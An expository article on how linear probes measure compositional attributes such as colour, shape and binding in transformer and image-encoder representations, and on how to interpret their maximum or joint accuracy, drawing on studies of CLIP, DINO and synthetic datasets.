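# Linear Probes for Compositional Attributes in Transformers, and How to Read Their Maximum Accuracy

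## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a neural network while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe can predict a property of the input from the activations alone, such as the colour of an object in a photograph or the tense of a sentence, then those activations encode the property in a form that a linear function can extract. Linear probes need little computing time, work on almost any architecture, and have become a common tool for studying what networks represent.

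An object has a colour, a shape and a size, and a network that handles red triangles and blue circles well may still fail on a blue triangle if its training images contained none. Researchers use probes to test whether a network represents such attributes separately and can recombine them. They usually report an accuracy, often the highest of many measurements. How much we can conclude from that accuracy depends on the probe's input, its training data and what the researchers compared the accuracy with.

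### From hidden states to a score

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (word pieces in a text, small square patches in an image) and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to the vectors it received. A layer's output vectors are called its hidden states, or activations. A model with 24 layers therefore has at least 24 places to attach a probe, each with one vector per token.

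To probe for colour, a researcher collects labelled images, runs them through the frozen model and stores the hidden states at a chosen layer. The classifier needs one vector per image, so the researcher usually averages over the tokens, a step known as pooling, or takes the vector of one designated token. Call the result h. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per colour, b holds one offset per colour, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b, and nothing in the model, so as to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct label. The score is the share of images outside the probe's training set for which the correct colour gets the highest probability. With only two colours all this amounts to a single direction in activation space and a threshold: on one side of a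 flat boundary the probe outputs "red", on the other "blue".

This form of the method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces a similar idea in language research to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio studied convolutional image classifiers, an older design than the transformer, and trained their probes to predict the same classes as the networks. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, rising almost nowhere in between. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that the labels could be anything,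 so probes can be used to test whether any layer holds information about a given factor.

Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. They also warn that a layer can have too many features. The early layers of Inception v3, one of the networks they probed, have a few million, and a linear probe on that many inputs can memorise its training set. This is possible because a linear boundary in d dimensions can separate d + 1 points under any labelling, as long as the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. To reduce the number of inputs, Alain and Bengio pooled the features or kept a random subset.

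Averaging token vectors can lose information about which attributes belong to the same object. Suppose each token's vector were the sum of a colour part and a shape part. If the objects covered equally many tokens, the average for a red cube beside a blue sphere would equal the average for a blue cube beside a red sphere. No probe on the average could then distinguish the two scenes, although the individual tokens still would. Experiments with a single object per image avoid this problem.

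### Factors, compositions and joint accuracy

A factor is a property that varies independently of the others in the data. The simplest useful case has three factors with two values each. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic images of this type, and *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) reused the dataset to compare image generators. Each image shows one object that is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. A composition is one choice of value for each factor, so there are eight compositions. Farid and colleagues write them as three binary digits, with 000 for the large red circle and 111 for the small blue triangle.

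Their generators train on 000 and the three compositions that differ from it in a single digit (001, 010 and 100). Every factor value occurs in that set. The other four compositions are held out. Three of them (011, 101 and 110) differ from the nearest training composition by one factor, and Farid and colleagues call these level-1. The last, 111, differs by two, so it is level-2.

When each sample has three binary factors, a probe's accuracy can mean its accuracy on one factor or its joint accuracy, the share of samples on which it gets all three right. Random guessing gets one factor right half the time and all three right ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of the time. A probe that is 90% accurate on each factor has a joint accuracy of 0.9³, or about 73%, if its errors on the three factors are independent. Its joint accuracy is 90% if the errors on all three factors fall on the same samples, and 70% if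 no two errors fall on the same sample. With independent errors, a joint accuracy of 90% requires about 96.5% accuracy on each factor.

Multiplying the factor accuracies also changes the shape of the joint accuracy curve. If accuracy on each of three factors climbs steadily from 60% to 80% to 95%, joint accuracy goes from 22% to 51% to 86%, and most of the rise seems to come late. Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that a capability that needs several concepts appears suddenly because progress on the separate concepts multiplies. In probe results, part of any steep rise in joint accuracy comes from this multiplication, and the curves for the single factors would show how much.

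Averaging accuracy over single factors can make a failure to produce new compositions look like partial success. If an image generator responds to every request for a held-out composition with the nearest composition from its training set, it gets two of three factors right on level-1 requests, an average of 67%, but its joint accuracy is zero. Farid and colleagues saw this failure in a generator trained with incomplete labels, which tended to draw a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one. Joint accuracy reveals such copying and can fall below the chance level because of it. One of their generators, which predicts discrete image tokens one after another, scored 6.2% on the small blue triangle. That is half the chance level, which points to a systematic error.

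### Hidden-state probes and output probes

In that last example, Farid and colleagues train one classifier per factor and apply it to the finished images, not to a generator's activations. They count an image as correct when all the classifiers pick the requested values. In their captions, they call the results "linear probe accuracies", a term other papers use for classifiers on internal activations. "Linear probe" can therefore mean either a hidden-state probe, which takes the activations of a frozen model at some layer as input, or an output probe, which is used to evaluate what the model has produced.

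A high score from an output probe is evidence that the model produced what was requested, such as a small blue triangle. The size, colour and shape must have been available somewhere inside the model and affected its output, but the score doesn't show in which layer or in what form. A hidden-state probe shows where and in what form an attribute is available, but not whether it affects the output, since a model may carry an attribute it doesn't use. A hidden-state probe on a generator could also score well just by recovering the request. The models of Farid and colleagues, for example, receive the requested factors as an input that acts on the transformer's blocks.

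An output probe also has measurement errors of its own. If each of three classifiers were right on 98% of clean images, with independent errors, even a flawless generator would be expected to score only about 94% jointly. And a classifier that has to choose between "circle" and "triangle" will label a smear as one of them. Farid and colleagues address this by checking that the classifiers' decisions are rarely borderline and by tracking image quality separately. This is reasonable for simple shapes, but they use the same method on photographs of faces, where it is harder to be sure that it works.

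### Where the composition is missing

The model and the probe are both trained on data, so the term "held-out" is ambiguous. A "held-out" composition may be absent from the model's training data, the probe's, both or neither.

| Model's training | Probe's training | What accuracy on the composition tests |
|---|---|---|
| includes it | includes it | whether the attributes are linearly decodable on familiar material |
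| omits it | includes it | whether the model represents, or produces, the attributes correctly in a combination new to it |
| includes it | omits it | whether the direction that marks an attribute is the same across combinations |
| omits it | omits it | both of the preceding points at once |

The compositions used to train a probe affect what its accuracy measures. Suppose a model has no separate code for colour, shape or size, only eight switches, one for each composition, of which exactly one is on. A probe trained on all eight compositions reads colour perfectly by adding up the four switches for blue objects. The same goes for shape and size, so joint accuracy is 100%. If the probe is trained on only seven compositions, the eighth switch is never on in its training data, so its output for the eighth composition is arbitrary. A probe trained on every composition can therefore score perfectly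 even if the representation has no compositional structure. If instead the activations are a sum of a colour vector, a shape vector and a size vector, the direction for blue is the same in the missing composition, and the probe succeeds there too.

Omitting compositions from the probe's training can also make a good representation look bad. Suppose a probe for colour learns only from the four compositions 000, 001, 010 and 100, in equal numbers. Three of the four are red, so always answering "red" earns 75% on that set, and the baseline there is 75% rather than 50%. Every triangle and every small object in the set is also red. If colour is at all noisy in the activations, the probe fits the training data better by treating "triangle" and "small" as evidence for red. Both features then push it towards red on the small blue triangle, and it may get the colour wrong even though the model represents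 it well.

This would be a defect in an output probe, because its job is to recognise whatever the generator draws. Farid and colleagues therefore train their output probes on all the compositions, including those the generator was not trained on (the second row of the table). That is the right choice for their question, but it gives a weaker result in a hidden-state experiment. A probe trained on labelled examples of the new composition can find a boundary that works for it even when the model encodes blue differently in triangles and in circles.

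Controlling which combinations the model has seen is harder, because the experimenter has to know what is in its training data, which for large models means hundreds of millions of images or more. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that even LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs of attribute and object. With a downloaded model, an experimenter can seldom be certain whether a pair is rare or absent, and usually has full control over only the probe's training set. Uselis and colleagues therefore also train models from scratch on datasets whose combinations they choose themselves.

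### What goes into an accuracy

Belinkov's review gives the standard framework for interpreting probe accuracy. It describes a probing experiment by four components: the original model f, the dataset used to train f, the probe g, and the dataset used to train and test g. The accuracy depends on all four, though researchers commonly attribute it to the model alone. They take a high score to show that a representation is of good "quality" or that a property is "readable" or "extractable" from it, often without defining these words, and a low score to show that the property is absent or unusable. We can't tell whether a score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, is high without a lower reference, such as the most frequent label or the same probe on an untrained network, and an upper one, such as a model trained directly for the task. He concludes that comparisons between representations are better supported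 than absolute claims about one.

A linear probe's accuracy depends on both how much information about the label the activations contain and how easily a linear classifier can extract it. Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rose with depth, even though each layer is computed from the one before and so, by the data processing inequality, cannot contain more information about the label. Accuracy rose because later layers rearrange the existing information so that a flat boundary can better separate the classes.

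Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, measured how much information about a label a linear probe misses. They estimated the information in the activations by subtracting a probe's average cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels, which tends to give an underestimate. They tested XLS-R, a 24-layer transformer trained on speech in many languages, on identifying which of 76 words an audio clip contained. The linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle of the network and lower towards the end. The estimates were higher when they trained the model's remaining layers along with the probe, in effect using those layers as a much more powerful probe. A probe with one hidden layer gave estimates between the two. Much of the word information that the linear probe missed in the later layers was therefore still there,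 in a form it could not extract.

The hump in the middle also depended on the task. It did not appear for phonemes, the single speech sounds, and it faded for words as Choi and colleagues dropped those with few examples. So the layer at which a linear probe is most accurate depends partly on the labels and the amount of data. The experiment used speech, with features averaged over time, and the peak may fall at a different layer for images, but its position very likely still depends on the probe and the task.

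A probe's accuracy can depend on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a network that encodes ownership has no fixed direction for black. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

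Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation be stated for a specific model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. They define the claim as true if some W and b have an expected error below a stated tolerance. A probe that performs well on enough fresh data is good evidence that such a W and b exist, but a probe that performs badly is weaker evidence that they don't, because training may have missed them if there was too little data or the optimiser stopped early.

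Small samples are a practical problem even for linear probes. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared how well a linear probe could tell past from present tense using BERT, a transformer language model, and GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignores context. The average gap in accuracy was 3.4 points with 64 test sentences, 4.9 with 256, 3.6 with 1,024, 0.9 with 4,096 and 3.2 with 16,384. The training sets grew along with the test sets. They found that 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect the difference reliably and 4,096 were enough. They attributed these swings to probe runs that ended with a poor fit, which qualifies the remark about convexity, since a given run may not reach the unique optimum. Results on single compositions often use less data. In one comparison, Farid and colleagues scored 256 generated images per composition. At an accuracy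 near 50%, sampling alone gives that score a margin of error of about six points either way.

Because many choices affect a probe's score, researchers often try several and report the best. A "maximum probe accuracy" can therefore be a maximum over different things. It can be taken over the layers of one finished model, or over checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, it can be taken over noise levels, meaning how much noise the input contained when the researcher read the activations. It can also be taken over settings such as the learning rate or model size, or over epochs, the passes through the data in the probe's own training. The best layer is a location inside one model, while the best checkpoint may be a model that further training has since undone, and the best probe epoch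 concerns only the probe. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio chose the epoch by stopping each probe according to a separate validation set of 10,000 images, and they reported its error on the test set. Choi and colleagues remark that many researchers simply pick the best-performing layer because it works well in practice. When researchers use the same test data to pick the best candidate and to report its score, selection bias inflates that score, and the inflation grows with the number of candidates and the noise in their scores.

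## Image encoders tested on unseen attribute combinations

An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding. If the encoder represents colour independently of shape, a probe that has learned "red" from circles and squares should also recognise red in a triangle. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tests this with pairs of factors, such as colour and shape. Each factor has n values, so a pair has n² combinations. During training, each value occurs in only k combinations: the first colour with shapes 1 to k, the second with shapes 2 to k + 1, and so on, wrapping round at the end. The training set therefore has nk combinations, and the other n(n − k) form the test set. Every value occurs equally often, so a probe cannot raise its accuracy by always answering "red", as it could in the lopsided four-composition example above.

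Uselis and colleagues built such grids from six sets of images. Colored-MNIST combines ten handwritten digits with ten colours, Shapes3D combines eight object sizes with eight hues, and dSprites shows a heart in six sizes and six orientations. PUG shows 60 kinds of computer-rendered animal on 60 backgrounds, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects that differ in shape and colour. The researchers made the sixth set, FSprites, themselves from 14 irregular outlines, each drawn by joining 5 to 15 points. The paper gives the second factor in FSprites as colour in one table and as orientation elsewhere. In all six sets, properties without labels, such as position, vary within each cell.

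The first experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch with three values per factor and two combinations per value. The networks classified combinations seen in training almost perfectly but often failed on unseen ones. On Colored-MNIST, accuracy for the digit dropped by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy dropped much less for at least one factor, such as orientation in FSprites, where the drop was only 3%.

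Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations when the training data included up to four times as many images of the same combinations. These runs used k = 1, which pairs each colour with exactly one shape, so a learner cannot tell from the labels whether "red" means the colour or the shape that always comes with it, however many such images are added. A run on MPI3D is a fairer test because each value occurred in two combinations, and extra images did not help there either. Accuracy improved when the training data included more values per factor or more combinations per value.

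Uselis and colleagues also tested these networks' features in two ways. A linear probe trained on every combination reached about 100% accuracy once the network's own training had covered a quarter of the combinations. The network's own linear classifier, which had not seen the test combinations, got only 60–80% of them right between 25% and 75% coverage, and passed 90% on most datasets only above 75% coverage. A probe trained on all combinations can therefore decode attributes almost perfectly from a network that still makes many mistakes on new combinations.

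### Linear and two-layer probes on FSprites

Uselis and colleagues then fitted probes to four pretrained encoders. One is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, and two are DINO models, which learn from images without labels or captions. The fourth is CLIP's image encoder, which was trained with a text encoder so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. All four predate FSprites, so they had not seen the test combinations, and neither had the probes. The table compares the accuracy of a linear probe and a probe with two hidden layers of 512 units, by the share of combinations in the probe's training set.

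| Encoder | Probe | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | linear | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | two-layer | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | linear | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | two-layer | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| DINO ViT-Large | linear | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| DINO ViT-Large | two-layer | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
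| CLIP ViT-Large | linear | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | two-layer | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These accuracies are averages over the two factors, and chance is 1 in 14, or about 7%. Joint accuracy, the share of images for which both factors are correct, is usually lower. An average of 0.86 is consistent with a joint accuracy from 0.72 to 0.86, and an average of 0.68 with one from 0.36 to 0.68. At 93% coverage the test set contains only 14 combinations, so failing completely on one of them lowers accuracy by about seven points.

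The scores are also maxima, because Uselis and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test combinations, to give the models the most favourable conditions. This "oracle" selection can only raise a score, so it makes low scores stronger evidence of failure. A linear probe on DINO ViT-Large that reached 0.68 would not have done better with a checkpoint chosen on separate data, but the 0.95 might have been somewhat lower.

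On DINO ViT-Large, the two-layer probe beats the linear probe by 2 points at 25% coverage and by 9 points at 93%. A larger probe can memorise more of its training images, but this helps little on unseen combinations, so the embeddings very probably contain regularities that hold for new combinations and that the linear probe misses. The factor may not be linearly decodable, or a suitable direction may exist that the training combinations do not determine. A linear probe trained on all 196 combinations could separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include one. At 93% coverage, however, every value has occurred with 13 of its 14 partners, so missing combinations can explain little of the remaining gap, which probably reflects information stored in a nonlinear form.

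A small gap between the two probes' accuracies is harder to interpret. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet ResNet-50 and CLIP embeddings are more linearly separable, because the two probes score similarly on them. But on the ImageNet network at 75% coverage, both probes get a quarter of the answers wrong. Equal error rates are weak evidence that the information is encoded linearly, because the information may be missing or both probes may generalise badly.

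### Linear factorisation in a two-by-two grid

An embedding is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector per factor value:

h(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube)

If this holds throughout the grid, 2n vectors generate all n² embeddings. Take two colours and two shapes. The sums imply that

h(blue sphere) = h(blue cube) + h(red sphere) − h(red cube)

so three embeddings determine the fourth. A linear probe's score is w·h + b, and its scores obey the same equation.

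Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, with the red cube at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0) and the red sphere at (0, 2). The blue sphere must then be at (2, 2). We fit a colour probe to only the first three points. The boundary with the widest margin between red and blue is the line x = 1. The blue sphere lies to its right, so the probe classifies it as blue. A shape probe fitted to the same three points has its boundary at y = 1 and classifies the missing object as a sphere. In the earlier network with one switch per composition, no such relation connected the missing case to the others.

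Additivity alone does not guarantee this result. If the red sphere is moved to (−2, 1), the blue sphere moves to (0, 1) and the embeddings are still exact sums. The widest-margin boundary for the three training points is still x = 1, but the blue sphere falls on the red side. Colour remains linearly decodable, since the line x + 2y = 1 separates both blue objects from both red ones, and a probe trained on all four combinations could find it. The original probe fails because the step from red to blue and the step from cube to sphere, which were perpendicular in the first layout, now point in nearly opposite directions. Changing a cube to a sphere therefore moves the embedding back towards red.

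Even then, we could calculate the missing embedding from the other three and add it to the probe's training set. Uselis and colleagues prove a general version of this for n values per factor. If the embeddings are exactly factored and the factor vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, two combinations per value suffice to construct a linear classifier that is correct on every unseen combination. Each training combination supplies one equation, u(colour) + u(shape) = average embedding, after subtraction of the overall mean. That makes 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. (The published proof calls them independent. One actually follows from the others, but this only leaves us free to move a constant vector from all the colours to all the shapes, which cancels in every sum.)

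Classifiers built by solving these equations for pretrained encoders worked well on some factors and poorly on others. All the encoders exceeded 90% on PUG's backgrounds. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2, the version of DINO behind the ViT-Large results, did best on shape, size and orientation. No encoder was close to perfect on every factor, so the embeddings are only partly sums.

### What reliable transfer requires

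In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what embeddings must look like if linear probes transfer to unseen combinations. They set three requirements. Divisibility means that for every combination, the embedding space has a region where the probes predict exactly that combination. Transferability means that probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly. Stability means that the probabilities the probes assign to an image don't depend on which permitted set they were trained on.

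For m factors with two values each, and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), they prove that these requirements force the embeddings to be linearly factored, with the step between the two values of each factor perpendicular to the step for every other factor. The theorem covers two kinds of training set. The first is any set of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total. The second contains a starting combination and the m combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor. With two factors, both kinds contain three of the four combinations, as in the example. Conversely, linearly factored embeddings with perpendicular steps are enough for transfer in this setting.

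The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data approaches the widest-margin boundary. If that boundary must stay the same whichever combinations are missing, every embedding must lie exactly on the margin. Changing the shape then cannot change the colour score, and the colour probe's weights must be parallel to the vector from red to blue.

Stability is a strict requirement, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. In the two-by-two grid, if the factors were slightly off perpendicular, the probabilities would shift but every classification would still be correct, whichever combination was missing. Probes can therefore still be accurate on new combinations when an encoder's factors are not quite perpendicular.

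They also show that linear probes can correctly classify every combination of m factors only if the embedding has at least m dimensions. This minimum does not depend on how many values each factor takes, because a single axis can hold many values. For example, if sizes 1 to 10 lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line, a probe can give size j the score jz − j²/2 at position z, which is highest for the size nearest z. In a stricter, idealised case, each probe score can take only two levels, "on" and "off", and the minimum is 1 + m(n − 1), where n is the number of values per factor. For six factors with ten values each, the two minimums are 6 and 55. Both assume that every combination can occur. If some cannot, the embedding may have fewer dimensions than factors, as in superposition.

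Uselis and colleagues tested how close real encoders come, using models from the CLIP and DINO families and from SigLIP, a later family of paired image and text encoders. They restricted the embeddings to directions the probes use and rescaled those to equal variance, so that a few large directions would not dominate. They then averaged embeddings to estimate a vector for each factor value and calculated R², the share of the embeddings' variance that the sums of these vectors explain. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between steps belonging to different factors (zero means perpendicular) was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

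They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Encoders with a higher R² had more accurate probes on the unseen combinations of PUG, dSprites and MPI3D, and the untrained encoder was low on both measures. This agrees with the theory but does not establish that factorisation causes the accuracy, because the encoders also differ in size, training data and objective, and better features might improve both R² and accuracy. The theorem also does not predict how accuracy should change when the structure is only partly present.

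### Which object is red?

All these experiments concern one pair of attributes per image. In a scene with two objects, probes for "red" and "cube" can both be right without showing whether the cube is the red one. Matching attributes to objects is called binding, and CLIP is a useful test case because it seems to fail at it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP an image and two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the caption whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the image's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, a set of rendered scenes with two coloured animals.

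They then probed each encoder separately, with one linear probe per kind of object. The cube probe takes the embedding of a whole scene and predicts the colour of its cube from eight options. On CLEVR, the probes averaged 96% accuracy on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. On PUG:SPARE, they averaged 95% and 100%. Each test scene combined two coloured objects in a pairing the probes had not seen. But the split was by whole scenes, so a red cube in a test scene could have appeared in training beside a different object. The experiment therefore tests binding in new scenes and provides little evidence about colour-shape pairs that are new to the probe.

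The paper compares probe accuracy with chance, 12%, which is too low a baseline for judging whether an encoder binds colours to objects. On CLEVR, a probe that could detect only which colours were present, with a random guess as to which belonged to the cube, would be right about 56% of the time. It would always be right when the two colours match, which happens in one scene type out of eight, and right half the time otherwise. As a better control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so binding probes can be quite accurate, at least for text, even when the encoder's training doesn't reward binding. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, but by 30 points for images and 15 for text, far less than the comparison with 12% suggests.

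A search task gives cleaner evidence. Each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere, so the same colours and shapes were present in every image. Linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while probes on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance. The test sets had only 100 images, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, but the difference between the two models is much larger.

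### Why the captions still don't match

A probe can place its weights wherever the labels require. CLIP's comparison of image and caption has no weights to adjust. With embeddings scaled to length one, CLIP prefers the correct caption t to the swapped caption t′ when

f(image) · (g(t) − g(t′)) > 0

where f and g are the image and text encoders. The difference g(t) − g(t′) holds whatever the text encoder has recorded about which colour goes with which object. The comparison works only if the image encoder records this along a matching direction. Koishigarina and colleagues found little agreement. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE.

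They then kept both encoders frozen and trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing between two captions rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE's. Gains on photographs were smaller, such as from 63% to 69% on the attribute questions in the ARO benchmark. A linear map can therefore recover much of the binding information in simple scenes, although CLIP's own matching does not use it.

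*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how the probes succeed. The embedding of a two-object scene is approximately the sum of two object vectors. Such sums account for up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings on PUG:SPARE, and up to 92% of the variance in its text embeddings on two-object captions. If each object vector were only a colour vector plus a shape vector, the sum would no longer bind colours to shapes, as happened in the earlier example of averaged token vectors.

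The additive structure that lets a colour probe transfer to a new shape cannot by itself represent which object has the colour, so an embedding also needs a part that depends on the combination. In CLIP, this part is fairly small. Sums of colour and animal vectors explain up to 71% of the image variance, and object vectors add 13 points. When Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the colour and animal vectors from the image embeddings, the accuracy of probes for these attributes fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. The same object probes reached 71% accuracy on an untrained image encoder, so part of CLIP's 96% does not depend on training.

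The extra part appears to follow no simple rule. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from lists of the objects' attributes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of objects absent from that training. For each encoder, they reported the highest accuracy across several network sizes and shares of objects used in training. Probes read single attributes from the predicted embeddings with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects, but accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20% on CLIP's image embeddings. Reporting the maximum strengthens the conclusion, because even the best of many attempts failed. This suggests that CLIP's encoders learn a separate code for each familiar object, in which case nothing makes the image and text codes for an unfamiliar object match. The researchers offer this as a likely reason for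 the failed matching, and they note that what counts as a simple rule here depends on the kinds of predictor they tried.

Paired encoders can learn such a rule. In the same paper, transformers trained from scratch on symbolic scenes matched scenes to unseen objects almost perfectly once training covered about half of the possible objects when there were 400, or about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. The rule that best described the successful models multiplies attribute vectors. For a simplified example with one number per attribute, let red and cube be +1, and blue and sphere −1. A red cube and a blue sphere each have the product +1, for a total of 2, while a blue cube and a red sphere total −2. Adding the attributes instead gives zero for both scenes, so sums can't distinguish them. The product also applies to combinations that never occurred in training, because it needs only the values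 of the separate attributes.

Crowded scenes are harder for linear probes. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell to around 60% when scenes had ten objects instead of two. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2 on images that each contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. It estimated how much information about which objects were present could be extracted from the token that summarises the whole image. A linear probe extracted 14.3% of this information, a quadratic probe (which can multiply pairs of activations) extracted 44.9%, and a deep network extracted 48.5%. The linear probe's share fell to 0.8% after subtracting what could be inferred just from knowing which colours and which shapes were present. Most of the information these probes could find in the summary token about which colour went with which shape was therefore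 in products of activations.

When Huang and colleagues instead gave a probe all the image's patch tokens and let it learn which ones to weight, it extracted 92.2% of the information about which colour went with which shape. More than half of that information was missing from DINOv2's summary token, or at least a deep probe couldn't extract it there.

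## SVG-World: accurate probes on random features

Probes can be fairly accurate even on an untrained network. In the binding experiments above, object probes reached 71% accuracy on an untrained image encoder. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that we should expect this from any network with enough units, so an accurate probe reveals little about how a network arranges its representation. The paper tests this argument on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes, using DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and several other encoders.

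The factors in SVG-World are mostly continuous, such as an object's horizontal position, so the probes are linear regressions. The score is R², the share of a factor's variance that the probe predicts on new images. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

### Why random features are enough

Suppose one factor is an object's position z, between 0 and 1, and a layer has d units with thresholds drawn uniformly at random from the same range. Each unit outputs 1 if z is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, so about 30% of the units are on when z is 0.3, and about 80% when z is 0.8. A probe that averages the units therefore recovers the position with an expected R² of 1 − 2/d, or 0.98 with 100 units.

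A linear probe can also read other functions of position from the same layer, without any training of the layer's units. For a smooth function g, we can weight each unit by the slope of g at its threshold. The average of the weighted units is then approximately g(z) − g(0), because adding up the slopes from 0 to z gives the total change in g.

The general version, which Kutluozen and colleagues adapt from a 2007 result by Rahimi and Recht, uses the same idea. Every random unit computes some function of the image. Suppose the factor equals a weighted average of such functions over all the units we might have drawn. The same weighted average over the d units we did draw then approximates the factor, with a squared error that falls as 1/d, as for any sample mean. For k factors, a total squared error of at most ε, and a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

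d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ)

units, where K is the largest output a unit can have and B measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the image. B could be enormous for a factor such as the position of a small animal in a busy picture. The formula also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, whereas a probe has to find them from a limited number of labelled images. It therefore doesn't settle what happens in real encoders, which have hundreds or a few thousand units.

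In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two coordinates from a square, passed them through 256 random cosine waves and fed the result to a small network with random weights. A linear probe's R² on the network's output rose with the network's width and was close to 1 at only about 100 units. At that width, the coordinates were as easy to decode from the random network as from one trained to report them. These inputs are an easier case than photographs because the 256 cosines are themselves random features, so the coordinates were probably almost linearly readable before they reached the network.

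### Predicting the activations from the factors

A probe predicts the factors from the activations and ignores any activity it doesn't need. Kutluozen and colleagues ask how much of the activity the factors account for. Let z̃ be the list of factors, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. They define a network f as a linear world model of these factors, with residual level σ², if

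f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + e(x)

where μ is a constant, and the residual e is uncorrelated with the factors and has at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute through Wz̃. The name suggests more than the definition requires. With a small σ², it means only that most of the variance in the activations is a linear function of the chosen factors.

Their main measure, reverse R², is the share of the activations' total variance explained by a linear regression on the factors. It equals 1/(1 + σ²) when the residual is as large as σ² allows. The ordinary probe score is the forward R². The idea of measuring the reverse direction comes from neuroscience, where researchers usually test how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also predicted the units from neurons in macaque visual cortex. Mappings between monkeys worked equally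 well in both directions, but mappings between networks and monkeys did not.

A network with two units is enough to show how the two scores can differ. Suppose z is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the units output z and 3z². The activations are then (−1, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 3). A probe can read z from the first unit, so forward R² is 1. In the other direction, z predicts the first unit perfectly, but the best linear prediction of the second unit is its average, 2, whatever z is. The units have variances of 2/3 and 2, and the regression explains only the first:

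reverse R² = (2/3) / (2/3 + 2) = 0.25

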